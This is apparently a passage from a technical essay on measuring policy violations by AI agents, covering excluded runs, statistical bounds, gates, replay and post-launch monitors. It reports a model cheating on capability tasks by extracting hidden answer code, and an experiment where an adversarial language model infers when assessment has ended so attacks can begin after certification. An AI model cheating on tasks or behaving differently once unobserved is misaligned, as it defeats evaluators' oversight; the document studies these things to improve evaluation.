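Huang's figures come from a single collection of telecom conversations and an agent model that is more than 18 months old. The rule checker, the support check and the monitor are simpler substitutes for published methods, so their counts don't measure how well those methods work. The 20 rules are one audited reading of the policy, not a complete specification, and a language model rather than a person audited the two support tests.

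Other studies have found violations in runs that a benchmark counts as successes, but the rates vary widely. Huang and colleagues tested their retail runs against only five rules, including ones on order status and where a refund may go. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 judge whether agents followed the policy, reported facts correctly and respected the customer's wishes. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients and requires them to get permission and evidence before certain steps.

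| Study | Setting | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Retail, five rules | 21 of 265 (8%) |
| *BABA-Bench* | Patient advocacy | 254 of 921 (28%) |
| Cao and colleagues | Airline and retail, three models | 27% to 78% |
| Huang | Telecom, 19 rules | 160 of 225 (71%) |
| Sharma and colleagues | Telecom, retail and airline, extracted rules | 48 of 58 (83%) |

The number and strictness of the rules probably account for much of the spread in the table, but the models and tasks also differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of the rules. A single rule can produce very few hidden violations. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) searched 1,368 retail runs for cases where the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, a violation the benchmark doesn't score. It found 17 such runs, 13 of which had received full marks.

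Hidden violations can also change which model looks best. In Cao and colleagues' retail tests, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. When they counted only successes without a violation, Kimi led 27% to 16%. Human reviewers checked all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 95% of them, so false positives from the judge are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The review covered only flagged runs, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed.

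The problem has persisted in much newer models. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reached all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs on *BABA-Bench*, more than any other model, but broke a rule in 36% of those successful runs. Across all models, the share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

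## Runs left out of the count

All 456 of Huang's runs stayed in the denominator, whether or not a check flagged them. In many evaluations, some runs end without a result the evaluator can score, and the violation rate covers only the rest.

Suppose the shop starts 1,000 new runs of its refund agent and 60 of them produce no score. In 15 of them the agent refuses the request, in ten it writes its closing message in a format the scoring script can't read, in 20 it reaches the step limit, and in five it never calls a tool. In the other ten, the simulated payment system crashes. If 94 of the remaining 940 runs contain a violation, the shop reports a rate of 10%.

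Of the runs left out, only the ten crashes have nothing to do with the agent. Real customers would encounter the refusals, garbled messages and unfinished jobs. An agent that runs out of steps may also have already paid out a wrong refund. If that happened in 12 of the 20 runs that ran out of steps, 106 of the 1,000 runs contain a violation, and the script missed 12 of them. The rate changes little here because few runs dropped out. When most runs drop out, the evaluator's choice of which runs to count can affect the rate more than the agent's behaviour does.

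### One rate calculated three ways

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated economies, where they did jobs such as deciding wages, managing a fund or pricing deliveries. Each of the 828 cases has a limit the agent must respect and some pressure to break it. In setting I, the pressure comes only from the agent's own performance target. In setting II, the user explicitly asks for the violation, and in setting III, another character in the scenario pushes for it.

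An attempt ends in a compliant action, a violation or no action. Ling and colleagues define the violation rate as

violations / (violations + compliant actions),

so attempts without an action drop out. They chose this rule so that an agent gets no credit for compliance when it does nothing.

GLM-5, an open model, had the lowest overall rate, at 8.5%, but in some tests it rarely acted. For the tests where it took no action in more than a fifth of attempts, Ling and colleagues also calculated the rate two other ways. In the minimum-wage test below, the user wants a salary below the legal minimum. In the hidden-fee test, the agent designs an offer for customers while its region is missing a profit target, and nobody asks it to conceal anything.

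| Test | No action | Rate if inaction is compliant | Rate if inaction is excluded | Rate if inaction is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, setting II | 71% | 17% | 57% | 88% |
| Hidden fee, setting I | 77% | 8% | 36% | 85% |

The percentages fit 48 attempts per test. For the minimum wage, that means eight illegal wages, six legal ones and 34 attempts without an action, so the three rates are 8/48, 8/14 and 42/48. The violation rate among the 34 is unknown, so the rate over all 48 attempts could be anywhere from 8/48 to 42/48. The published 57% (8/14) must lie in that range, and it is the least certain of the three rates because it rests on only 14 attempts.

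The 17% is how often such a request leads to an illegal wage. The 57% is the chance that a wage is illegal, given that the agent sets one. The 88% is a worst case, in which every idle attempt would have ended in a violation if the agent had acted. That is probably too pessimistic, but ignoring it would be rash if a user can ask again or if the developer plans to make the agent use its tools more reliably.

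The reason the agent did nothing also matters, but the "no action" category doesn't record it. In the minimum-wage test, declining is what a careful employee would do. In the hidden-fee test, the request was legitimate, so an agent that did nothing failed at its job, although it didn't mislead any customer.

Ling and colleagues state that their conclusions hold under all three treatments. This is plausible for their main conclusion, that no model is reliably safe, but less so for GLM-5's ranking first. Their table covers 11 tests, ten of which have internally consistent figures. In those ten, GLM-5 took no action about 250 times, a tenth of all its attempts in the study. Adding just these to its violations would raise its overall rate from 8.5% to about 18%. The published rate for GPT-5.4, in second place, is 10.7%. That might rise too, but the table gives the three treatments only for GLM-5.

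### Unanswered runs in an enterprise benchmark

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves out far fewer runs. Era by Eon is a product that simulates a company's business software, including its customer records, support tickets and chat. In one of the 41 tasks, the user asks the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that the record is up to date. The system rejects the change, and the agent commits a violation if it still reports success. A gateway blocks and records every change the agents attempt, so the graders can judge what each agent tried to do.

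Sadon and colleagues ran 19 models three times on every task, for a total of 2,337 runs. In 33 of them the model gave no usable answer, because it broke the required format, refused to start, hit an error at the provider or let the conversation grow too long. They exclude these runs from the violation rate, report how many each model had, and warn that the exclusion favours a model that refuses to start a hard task.

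A reader can redo the calculation from the counts. Of the 2,304 answered runs, 918 (39.8%) contained a violation. The rate over all runs is 39.3% if the unanswered ones were all clean and 40.7% if they were all violations. How unanswered runs are counted therefore hardly affects the overall rate, but it can change a close ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate, with 26 violations in 120 answered runs (21.7%). If its three unanswered runs count as violations, its rate rises to 23.6%, above GPT-6 Astra's 22.0%. The benchmark can't reliably separate these two models, and Sadon and colleagues place them in the same tier.

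It is debatable whether the exclusion flatters Claude Opus 5.5. Leaving out the three runs gives a lower violation rate than penalising the model's refusals would, but a higher one than accepting them as correct. All three runs come from a task in which a senior-sounding user presses the agent to purge records that company policy says it must keep, so the agent should refuse. Counting the refusals as correct gives a rate of 26 in 123, or 21.1%, slightly below the published figure.

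The benchmark does count a refusal as a violation when the model refuses a "safe twin", a task that looks the same as another but asks for something proper. This happened in seven runs.

Unhelpful runs that stay in the denominator can affect the violation rate more than the 33 runs left out of it. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, is also in the top tier, with violations in 28 of 122 answered runs (23%). It did the task correctly in only 30 runs, and the other 64 contain neither a violation nor a correct result. If we count only the runs that ended in a violation or in correct work, the rate is 48% for Nova Pro (28 of 58) and 23% for GPT-6 Astra (27 of 115). The comparison is rough, because the 64 runs include wrong answers as well as declined work, but it suggests that Nova Pro's rate is low in large part because it got so little done.

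### Inconclusive tests in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem with scans that nobody can read. They usually present a test's accuracy in a two-by-two table of positive and negative results for patients with and without the disease. An unreadable scan doesn't fit in this table, so many studies leave the patient out. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, examined a table with a third row for inconclusive results. Under intention-to-diagnose analysis, each inconclusive result counts as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not.

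Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) provide a full set of counts in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*. They studied 300 women with a growth on or near an ovary, all of whom had surgery, so a laboratory could establish which growths were cancerous. The methods they compared included the Simple Rules, a checklist of five ultrasound features that suggest cancer and five that suggest a benign growth. The checklist was inconclusive in 74 cases.

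| Simple Rules | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as malignant | 83 | 5 |
| No verdict | 51 | 23 |
| Classified as benign | 21 | 117 |
| Total | 155 | 145 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers a test detects, and specificity is the share of benign growths it clears. If we drop the middle row, sensitivity is 83/104 (79.8%) and specificity is 117/122 (95.9%). An intention-to-diagnose analysis counts that row as errors, which lowers sensitivity to 83/155 (53.5%) and specificity to 117/145 (80.7%).

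The choice also changes how the checklist compares with ChatGPT, which Soccio and colleagues used to classify the same growths from an expert's written description. ChatGPT's results were inconclusive in 27 cases. When inconclusive cases are dropped, the two methods detect almost the same share of cancers (79.4% for ChatGPT), but only because this excludes the third of cancers for which the checklist was inconclusive. By intention to diagnose, ChatGPT detects 72.3%, almost 19 points more than the checklist.

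Intention to diagnose is harsh by design, and no hospital could produce both of its figures at once. Its sensitivity assumes that doctors dismiss the 51 inconclusive cancers, and its specificity assumes that they raise an alarm over the 23 inconclusive benign growths, but doctors can't yet tell the two groups apart. A hospital that referred all 74 women to a specialist would catch 134 of the 155 cancers at this stage, a sensitivity of 86.5%, with the same specificity of 80.7%. The right way to count an inconclusive result therefore depends on what the hospital does next, just as the right way to count an idle agent depends on what the user or the software does next.

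### When exclusion is justified

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, argue that intention to diagnose can be the less accurate method. They reanalysed 26 studies of heart scans collected by Schuetz and colleagues. Pooled sensitivity was 98.0% when unreadable scans were excluded and 91.7% by intention to diagnose. Ma and colleagues defend the higher figure on the assumption that results are missing at random, which here means that, among patients with the disease, whether a scan is unreadable is unrelated to whether the test would have detected the disease. If so, the readable scans are a fair sample, and excluding the rest doesn't bias sensitivity. The same holds for specificity among patients without the disease.

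They tested this on simulated studies with a true sensitivity of 70% and a tenth of the results missing. Dropping the missing results gave almost exactly the right answer, while the intention-to-diagnose estimate was about an eighth too low. But the simulations were built on the assumption in dispute, so they can't show that it holds for real scans. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, heart scans are often unreadable where the vessels are calcified, and doctors forced to judge those scans would probably make more mistakes than usual.

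*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* points to a similar link between difficulty and inconclusive results. It tested examiners who judge whether two spent cartridges came from the same gun. Cartridges from one model, a Beretta, were harder to compare, but the examiners' measured sensitivity on them was lower only when the calculation included inconclusive decisions.

For an agent, the equivalent condition is that the reason a run dropped out is unrelated to whether it would have contained a violation. The ten crashes of the shop's payment system meet this condition if they happen at random, but not if the system tends to crash on large refunds, which are also the most likely to break the $100 limit. Repeating the crashed runs is safer than dropping them because it keeps the mix of tasks the same.

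*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes invalid results, such as a blurred image that reveals nothing about the patient's condition, from valid measurements that fall between clearly positive and clearly negative. A crashed simulator likewise reveals nothing about the agent, but a refusal is something the agent did, so leaving it out is hard to justify. Leaving out time-outs is also hard to justify, since difficult tasks tend to take more steps and give the agent more chances to break a rule.

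### Cheating runs in a capability measure

The same choice can distort a measure of a model's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

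METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5–40 hours. When it discarded the cheating runs, the estimate rose to 71 hours and the interval widened to 13–11,400 hours, with an upper bound equal to more than five years of full-time work. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

Discarding the runs left no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this capable, so it isn't a neutral option. Scoring the runs as failures keeps the tasks in but assumes that the model couldn't have solved them honestly, which may be wrong in some cases. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model is not far beyond the state of the art.

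In a safety evaluation, these runs would count as violations, because METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task forbids. An evaluator who discarded them as invalid before counting violations would report that GPT-5.6 Sol never cheated.

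## What test results can support about deployment

A good defence may have no violations in the runs evaluators count, but its true violation rate can still be above zero. An agent that breaks a rule once in a thousand runs on average has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test runs without a violation.

### The bound after a clean test

Suppose each run has the same probability p of containing a violation, and the runs are independent. The probability that all n runs are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

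(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes n test runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. An agent with a higher rate would pass the whole test less than one time in 20. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean runs, and a single violation among them would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

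Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the calculation round and asks how often an unsafe model would pass. For a given true rate of harmful answers, these are the chances that a model gives none at all in a test:

| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

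AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviews has 2,100. If a model produces no violations on AdvBench, that is strong evidence that its violation rate is below 1%, but almost no evidence that it is below 0.01%. Comparing two models takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 0.5% and a rate of 1%.

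### Repeated runs of the same task

In 456 runs, the telecom agent never broke the rule limiting it to one tool call per message, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.66% on its violation rate. But these runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. If the agent never has a reason to make two calls at once in a task, running that task four times provides little more information than running it once. Huang therefore counts the 114 tasks as the independent units, which gives a bound of 2.6%.

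Other studies have measured how similar the results of repeated attempts are. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.48, where 1 means that they always agree. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed all eight attempts at 83 tasks and solved all eight at ten, so its results varied on only 35.

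A standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With four runs per task and a correlation of 0.48, the design effect is 2.44, so the 456 telecom runs would count as about 187 independent ones, giving a bound of 1.6%. Counting tasks is safer, because this correction is only a rough guide. The correlation comes from a different benchmark, since it can't be estimated from the telecom runs, which had no violations and therefore no variation. Kaur also notes that putting a corrected sample size into the formula for independent runs is an approximation.

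Repeated runs are more useful for estimating an agent's performance on the same tasks than on new ones. The coding agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another. Its developers estimate that when the same tasks are run again, chance alone changes the success rate by about 1.0 percentage point (one standard deviation), less than the 1.75 points given by the formula for independent runs. For a new set of 128 similar tasks, their figures imply about 3 points, because most of the variation comes from which tasks are in the set. Deployment resembles running a new set of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction: further runs improve the estimate for each existing task but don't add independent tasks.

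Rewording a task to get more test cases creates a similar problem. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, derives its 600 user requests from 60 originals and widens its confidence intervals to allow for this. If a model broke no law on any of the 600 requests, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.5% if every request were counted as independent, but 4.9% if only the 60 originals were.

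### Adding up covered and uncovered runs

Suppose the shop tests 10,000 runs in which its gate examines every action that could break a rule, and 20 runs that include something the gate doesn't examine. None of the runs contains a violation, and 90% of runs in real use are of the covered type. The end-to-end violation rate is 0.9·r_c + 0.1·r_u, where r_c and r_u are the rates on covered and uncovered runs, so the shop needs an upper bound on each. To have 95% confidence that both bounds hold, it calculates each with 97.5% confidence, replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.025.

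| | Clean runs | Upper bound on rate | Share of real use | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 10,000 | 0.037% | 90% | 0.033% |
| Uncovered | 20 | 16.8% | 10% | 1.684% |
| All | 10,020 | | | 1.717% |

The shop can claim that at most about 1.7% of runs contain a violation. The covered runs alone would have given a bound of 0.03%, almost 60 times lower. (Splitting the confidence equally is slightly wasteful. A joint calculation, which looks for the worst pair of rates that would still produce 10,020 clean runs 5% of the time, gives 1.4%.)

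The 20 uncovered runs account for 98% of the bound. If the shop tested 100,000 covered runs instead of 10,000, the bound would fall only from 1.72% to 1.69%, and no number of covered runs could bring it below 1.68%. Twenty more clean uncovered runs would lower it from 1.72% to 0.91%. With the same 10,020 tests, the shop would get the lowest bound by testing about three covered runs for every uncovered one. If all of them were clean, the bound would be 0.06%.

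A random sample from real use would be better still. If the shop drew 10,020 independent runs at random and found no violation, it could claim a violation rate of at most 0.03% without knowing the coverage, because about a thousand of those runs would be uncovered. Before launch, though, there is no real use to sample, so the shop has to assemble its tests by type.

### Coverage is an estimate too

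The calculation above assumed 90% coverage, but the shop would have to estimate coverage from real use. If it drew 200 runs at random and found that the gate fully covered 180 of them, the uncovered share would be 10% in the sample but could plausibly be 15% among all runs.

The shop now has three uncertain quantities, so it divides the 5% chance of error by three. At that confidence level, the uncovered share is at most about 15.5%, and the violation rate is at most 18.5% in uncovered situations and 0.041% in covered ones. The bound on R becomes 0.155 × 18.5% + 0.845 × 0.041%, or 2.9%. Although no test found a violation, uncertainty about coverage has raised the bound by more than a percentage point.

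Sampling more runs would reduce this part of the uncertainty and takes little work, because someone only has to check which tools the agent called, not whether it used them correctly. The shop should count the calls in the payment and loyalty systems' own records rather than in the gate's log, and take a new sample whenever the agent gains a tool.

### What the agent does after a refusal

All these bounds apply to the system that ran in the test. Adding a gate creates a different system, because each refusal puts the agent in a situation it never meets without the gate. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the gate sends the agent a short explanation of each refusal, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. If the gate approves none of its proposals within a fixed number of retries, the run ends and counts as unsuccessful.

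Evaluators can save time by replaying old logs through a new gate. Suppose the shop has logs of its agent working without a gate, and they contain 60 forbidden card refunds and 100 wrong store credits. The gate would have stopped 51 of the refunds, so the replay predicts 109 remaining violations. But in those 51 cases, the logs show only what the agent did after the payment went through. After a refusal, it might apologise, offer a smaller refund or grant the same amount as store credit. If each refusal leads to at most one new violation and nothing else changes, the real total could range from 109 to 160.

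*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that analysing ungated runs cannot, in general, establish how a system will behave once a gate is added. It constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate, with a checker that is equally accurate on both. After the gate's first refusal, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out what a replay can establish. In their example, a monitor assigns risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 to the four actions in a run. A new gate will act on any score above 0.94, so the log reliably shows what would happen up to the third action. If the gate ends the run there, any harm from the first two actions remains, but any later harm is prevented. A log that records only whether the run caused harm, and not when, can't show whether the gate would have prevented that harm. If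 the gate refuses the third action and lets the agent try again, even a log with exact times doesn't show what happens next.

As with uncovered actions, an evaluator without further evidence can only bound the rate of harm by assuming that either none or all of these continued runs end in harm. The gap between the bounds can be as wide as the share of runs in which the gate would refuse an action and let the agent continue, so gates that intervene often are the hardest to assess from old logs.

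Zhao and colleagues tested this with an agent that runs shell commands in a sandbox. Their log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough on its own to approve or reject either of two proposed gates that let the agent retry. They then restored the sandbox to its saved state just before each refusal and ran only the remaining steps. For both gates, this led to the same decision as live testing and used half the agent calls they calculated a live test would have needed. Replay worked better for gates that end the run, but when the log left out the timing of harm, the upper limit they could certify rose by as much as 2.5 times.

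The predictions also failed when the agent's instructions mentioned the gate, since an agent told about a gate may behave differently even before the gate refuses anything. A replay also relies on the model and tools staying the same, so it can't support a claim about a release that changes both the gate and the model.

In Huang's telecom study, a gate for the contract rule rejected all 30 forbidden line restorations when recorded runs were replayed through it. But the study includes no runs of the gated agent, so Huang's ledger lists no evidence on whether that agent follows the other 19 rules, including the seven that the ungated agent never broke. An agent that can't restore a line might break one of them, for instance by telling the customer that it has restored the line or by making several other tool calls at once.

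The change in behaviour can be large in either direction. Refusals can make an agent less active, as with Yu and colleagues' gated airline agent, which made only a third as many changes as the ungated one. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models the opposite danger for robots that work with people. A replay compares the robot's choices with a fixed record of what a person did, so after a mistake the next comparison still starts from the person's state. In real use, the mistake leaves the robot in a less familiar state, where another mistake is more likely. If each mistake adds five percentage points to a 1% error rate, the rate is 6% after the first mistake.

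Live tests avoid the problem. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) put a small guard model in front of a web agent and let the agent retry after each refusal. The guard blocked 72% of the proposals that broke a policy. The share of tasks the agent completed within policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, much less than the blocking rate might suggest. After each refusal, an agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

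### Different customers and different requests

The people using an agent can also differ from those in the test. Many agent benchmarks, including τ²-bench, have a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more uniform and cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong.

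In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Switching the model that simulated the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

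Both studies measured task success, so they don't show how violation rates would change. A violation rate from simulated customers would probably be too low, even with perfect coverage and thousands of runs, because a customer who keeps arguing gives an agent more chances to break a rule than a simulated customer who accepts the first refusal.

The requests in a test can also differ from those in deployment. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but only about 0.06 against the real queries. The real queries come from ordinary use, so this doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble the real attacks they were designed to imitate. Kaur's more general point, which doesn't depend on these scores, is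 that a clean test result supports a limit on the harm rate only for the kind of input tested. Extending that limit to other inputs requires an assumption about how the two are related.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the resulting error can be. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Let ε be the share of test cases with the rare condition, δ its share in real use, L the difference in average loss between cases with and without the condition, and m the number of random test cases. In the worst case, any estimate of deployed risk will be wrong on average by at least

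(δL/4)·(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The last factor is the chance that the test contains no snow. Suppose one test drive in a thousand is snowy, the evaluator samples 500 drives, and the buyer drives only in snow. There is a 61% chance that the sample includes no snowy drives. If snow could raise the accident rate by 20 percentage points, the average error is at least three points, whatever statistical method the evaluator uses.

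The evaluator can easily correct for snow by testing snowy drives separately and weighting the results by how often the buyer drives in snow, as with covered and uncovered runs. The problem is more troubling when nobody knows which condition matters, because the evaluator doesn't know what to test more often.

### When an adversary chooses the situation

The weights in an end-to-end rate are meaningful when they come from customers who ask for what they need. A fraudster who learned that the gate ignores store credit would request only store credit, so the gate would cover none of their requests. They would also favour the requests that most often succeed, so their violation rate could exceed the 10% average for store credits. For such an adversary, the relevant figure is the violation rate in the worst situation they can bring about, which could be close to 100% for an agent with an average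 of 1%.

An average violation rate measured in a test depends on the mix of cases the evaluator chose, even if the test is full of attacks. A protection that holds in every situation doesn't depend on that mix. For example, if every payment passes through a $100 limit, no payment exceeds $100, however often someone asks for more.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a limit on what any test before launch can guarantee against an adversary who also chooses when to act. An evaluator observes a system for as long as necessary, then issues an irrevocable certificate, and nobody inspects the system afterwards. The adversary can interfere with the system but waits until the certificate is issued. During the assessment, the system therefore behaves exactly as it would without an adversary, so the evaluator has nothing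 to detect.

Suppose the certificate authorises H further runs. Let p be the violation rate without interference and v the rate with it, and suppose the evaluator certifies a system that nobody is interfering with at least 1 − γ of the time. The adversary can then cause, on average, at least

H·(v − p)·(1 − γ)

additional violations. The proof compares the attacked system with an identical one that has no adversary. Both produce the same observations up to the certificate, so both receive it at the same moment and with the same probability. Each later run then adds v − p violations on average.

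The adversary can cause at least 466 extra violations over 1,000 runs after certification if the violation rate is 1% normally and 50% under attack, and a clean system has a 95% chance of being certified. Making the test longer or stricter doesn't change this minimum as long as clean systems still pass equally often, and a test that clean systems can't pass is of little use.

In this case, the error is applying the certificate's bound on the violation rate to what happens after the assessment. The certificate itself isn't false, and the evaluator may have bounded the rate correctly during the assessment.

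Singh checked that such a change in behaviour can happen in practice, using AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. The system first earned its certificate in each of 48 trials. Singh then continued each trial twice from the same point, once with interference and once without. There were 96 violations in 192 tasks with interference, and none in 191 tasks without it, where one further task timed out. Even if the timed-out task counts as a violation, interference added 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

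The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The adversary must leave everything the evaluator can see unchanged, including patterns across runs, must know when the certificate has arrived, and must still have access afterwards. In another experiment, Singh relaxed the assumption about knowing when the certificate has arrived. A language model played the adversary and received only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. The model's average estimate of the probability that the assessment had ended was 0.07 before the certificate and 0.74 afterwards. The hints also seemed to increase violations by 0.67 per trial, but this result is less certain, because when Singh counted the trials without a usable outcome in the least favourable way, the increase fell to 0.28 and the confidence interval included zero.

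The theorem no longer applies if a developer makes one of its assumptions false, for example by cutting off the adversary's access before launch or by continuing to inspect the system. Singh analyses a monitor that keeps counting violations after launch and permanently shuts the system down once the count is implausibly high for a stated reference rate. For 1,000 runs, a reference rate of 1% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor allows at most about 133 violations above the reference rate, whatever the adversary does. Over 10,000 runs the limit is about 431, while the figure without the monitor grows tenfold to 4,655.

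In 48 live trials of 24 tasks each, the monitor reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per trial, although the adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its current count. It shut down 45 of the 48 attacked systems and none of the 48 that were not attacked. Much of the reduction came from the systems doing less work, as they carried out about 12 tasks on average instead of 24. The violation rate per task carried out fell from 50% to 31%.

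The guarantee assumes that the monitor receives a correct record of whether each run contained a violation. A monitor that relied on the gate's log would miss every bad store credit, so the shop would have to audit those runs separately. The audits would also have to be quick, because shutting the agent down doesn't recover money it has already paid out.

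## How to report coverage beside violation rates

Readers need the counts behind a published violation rate to estimate deployed risk, and developers differ in how many of these counts they publish. OpenAI gave Codex's approval rate both for the requests its reviewing model examined and for all actions. From these two rates, readers can roughly estimate the share of actions the model examined, which was small. Anthropic gave the number of ordinary tool calls in its dataset, but not how many of them had skipped the classifier.

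Other documents have no usable rate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the model cards that developers publish to describe models anyone can download. Their safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". They don't explain how the developer tested the model, which failures turned up, or what kinds of attack weaken its safeguards. The number of safety-related words in a card depended more on the model's developer than on its popularity. Cards from Meta and Google had many and cards for Qwen models had few, although a word count can't show whether a card contains anything a reader could check.

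Two documents may not be comparable even if both give complete counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying quantity, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if their underlying quantities are comparable. For example, a new treatment isn't shown to be better if more patients survive two years on it than survived three years on the old one. To define the quantity, evaluators have to specify what counts as a success, which goals the attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions of the attack. They have to specify the same three things for a conditional safety claim, where the conditions include the definition of a covered situation.

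### Operational design domains

Engineers who build self-driving cars start by writing down the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend it to work. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) gives the example of German city traffic at up to 60 km/h, by day and night and in varying weather.

The domain applies to the whole vehicle, not to any one safeguard. The refund agent's domain would include store credit because customers will ask for it, even though the gate has no rules for it. The shop has to measure coverage against the agent's domain, because measuring against the gate's own specification will always give 100%.

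Test data can also miss part of the domain. Hüger's protocol, RISC, divides a pool of data into slices, each defined by a condition that could make driving riskier, such as darkness or a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car. A slice gets a higher weight if a mistake there would be severe, the condition is common, hazards are hard to detect, or good average results might lead people to trust the system too much. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices. Engineers then examine the images with the highest scores and publish the results with the number of images in each slice.

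Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from a car's front camera, with a budget of 200 images to examine. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of images:

| Slice | Pool of 1,000 | Random 200 | 200 chosen by simple rules | 200 with highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Glare | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Dense crowd | 26 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 100 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
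| Pedestrian near a vehicle | 122 | 30 | 24 | 122 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 249 | 47 | 46 | 166 |

Night scenes make up 0.2% of the pool, so no selection method could have found more than two. If the detector had spotted every pedestrian in both, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at night would still be 78%. The risk ranking also dropped all three glare images, because 200 others scored higher. RISC's reporting rule is to publish the measured result anyway and state which risky slices have too little data to support a conclusion. Hüger doesn't say how many images are enough, so an evaluator who adopts the rule should set a minimum in advance.

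The table has no slice for pedestrians at crosswalks. Hüger got the idea for one from a language model, but left it out because the simple signals used to tag images couldn't identify these pedestrians reliably. A list of coverage gaps should include conditions like this one, which somebody thought of but couldn't measure.

The experiment's main result also depends on its denominator. The share of examined images that revealed a "critical failure" rose from 34.0% with random selection to 98.5% with risk ranking. An image counts only if the detector missed a pedestrian and the image belongs to a slice. Since 634 of the 1,000 images belong to no slice, a random sample could be expected to score at most about 37%, however badly the detector did. Most of the increase therefore comes from choosing images that belong to a slice. Hüger warns that the measure shows how productive an audit is and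 doesn't estimate general performance.

The tagging method also distorts the results, because three of the slices rely on a detector's own output and so exclude any image in which it detected nobody. This helps explain why the miss rate was lower in the supposedly harder set (87.3% of pedestrians) than in the random set (95.5%). A shop that used its gate's log to define coverage would make a similar mistake.

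### A term for what the list leaves out

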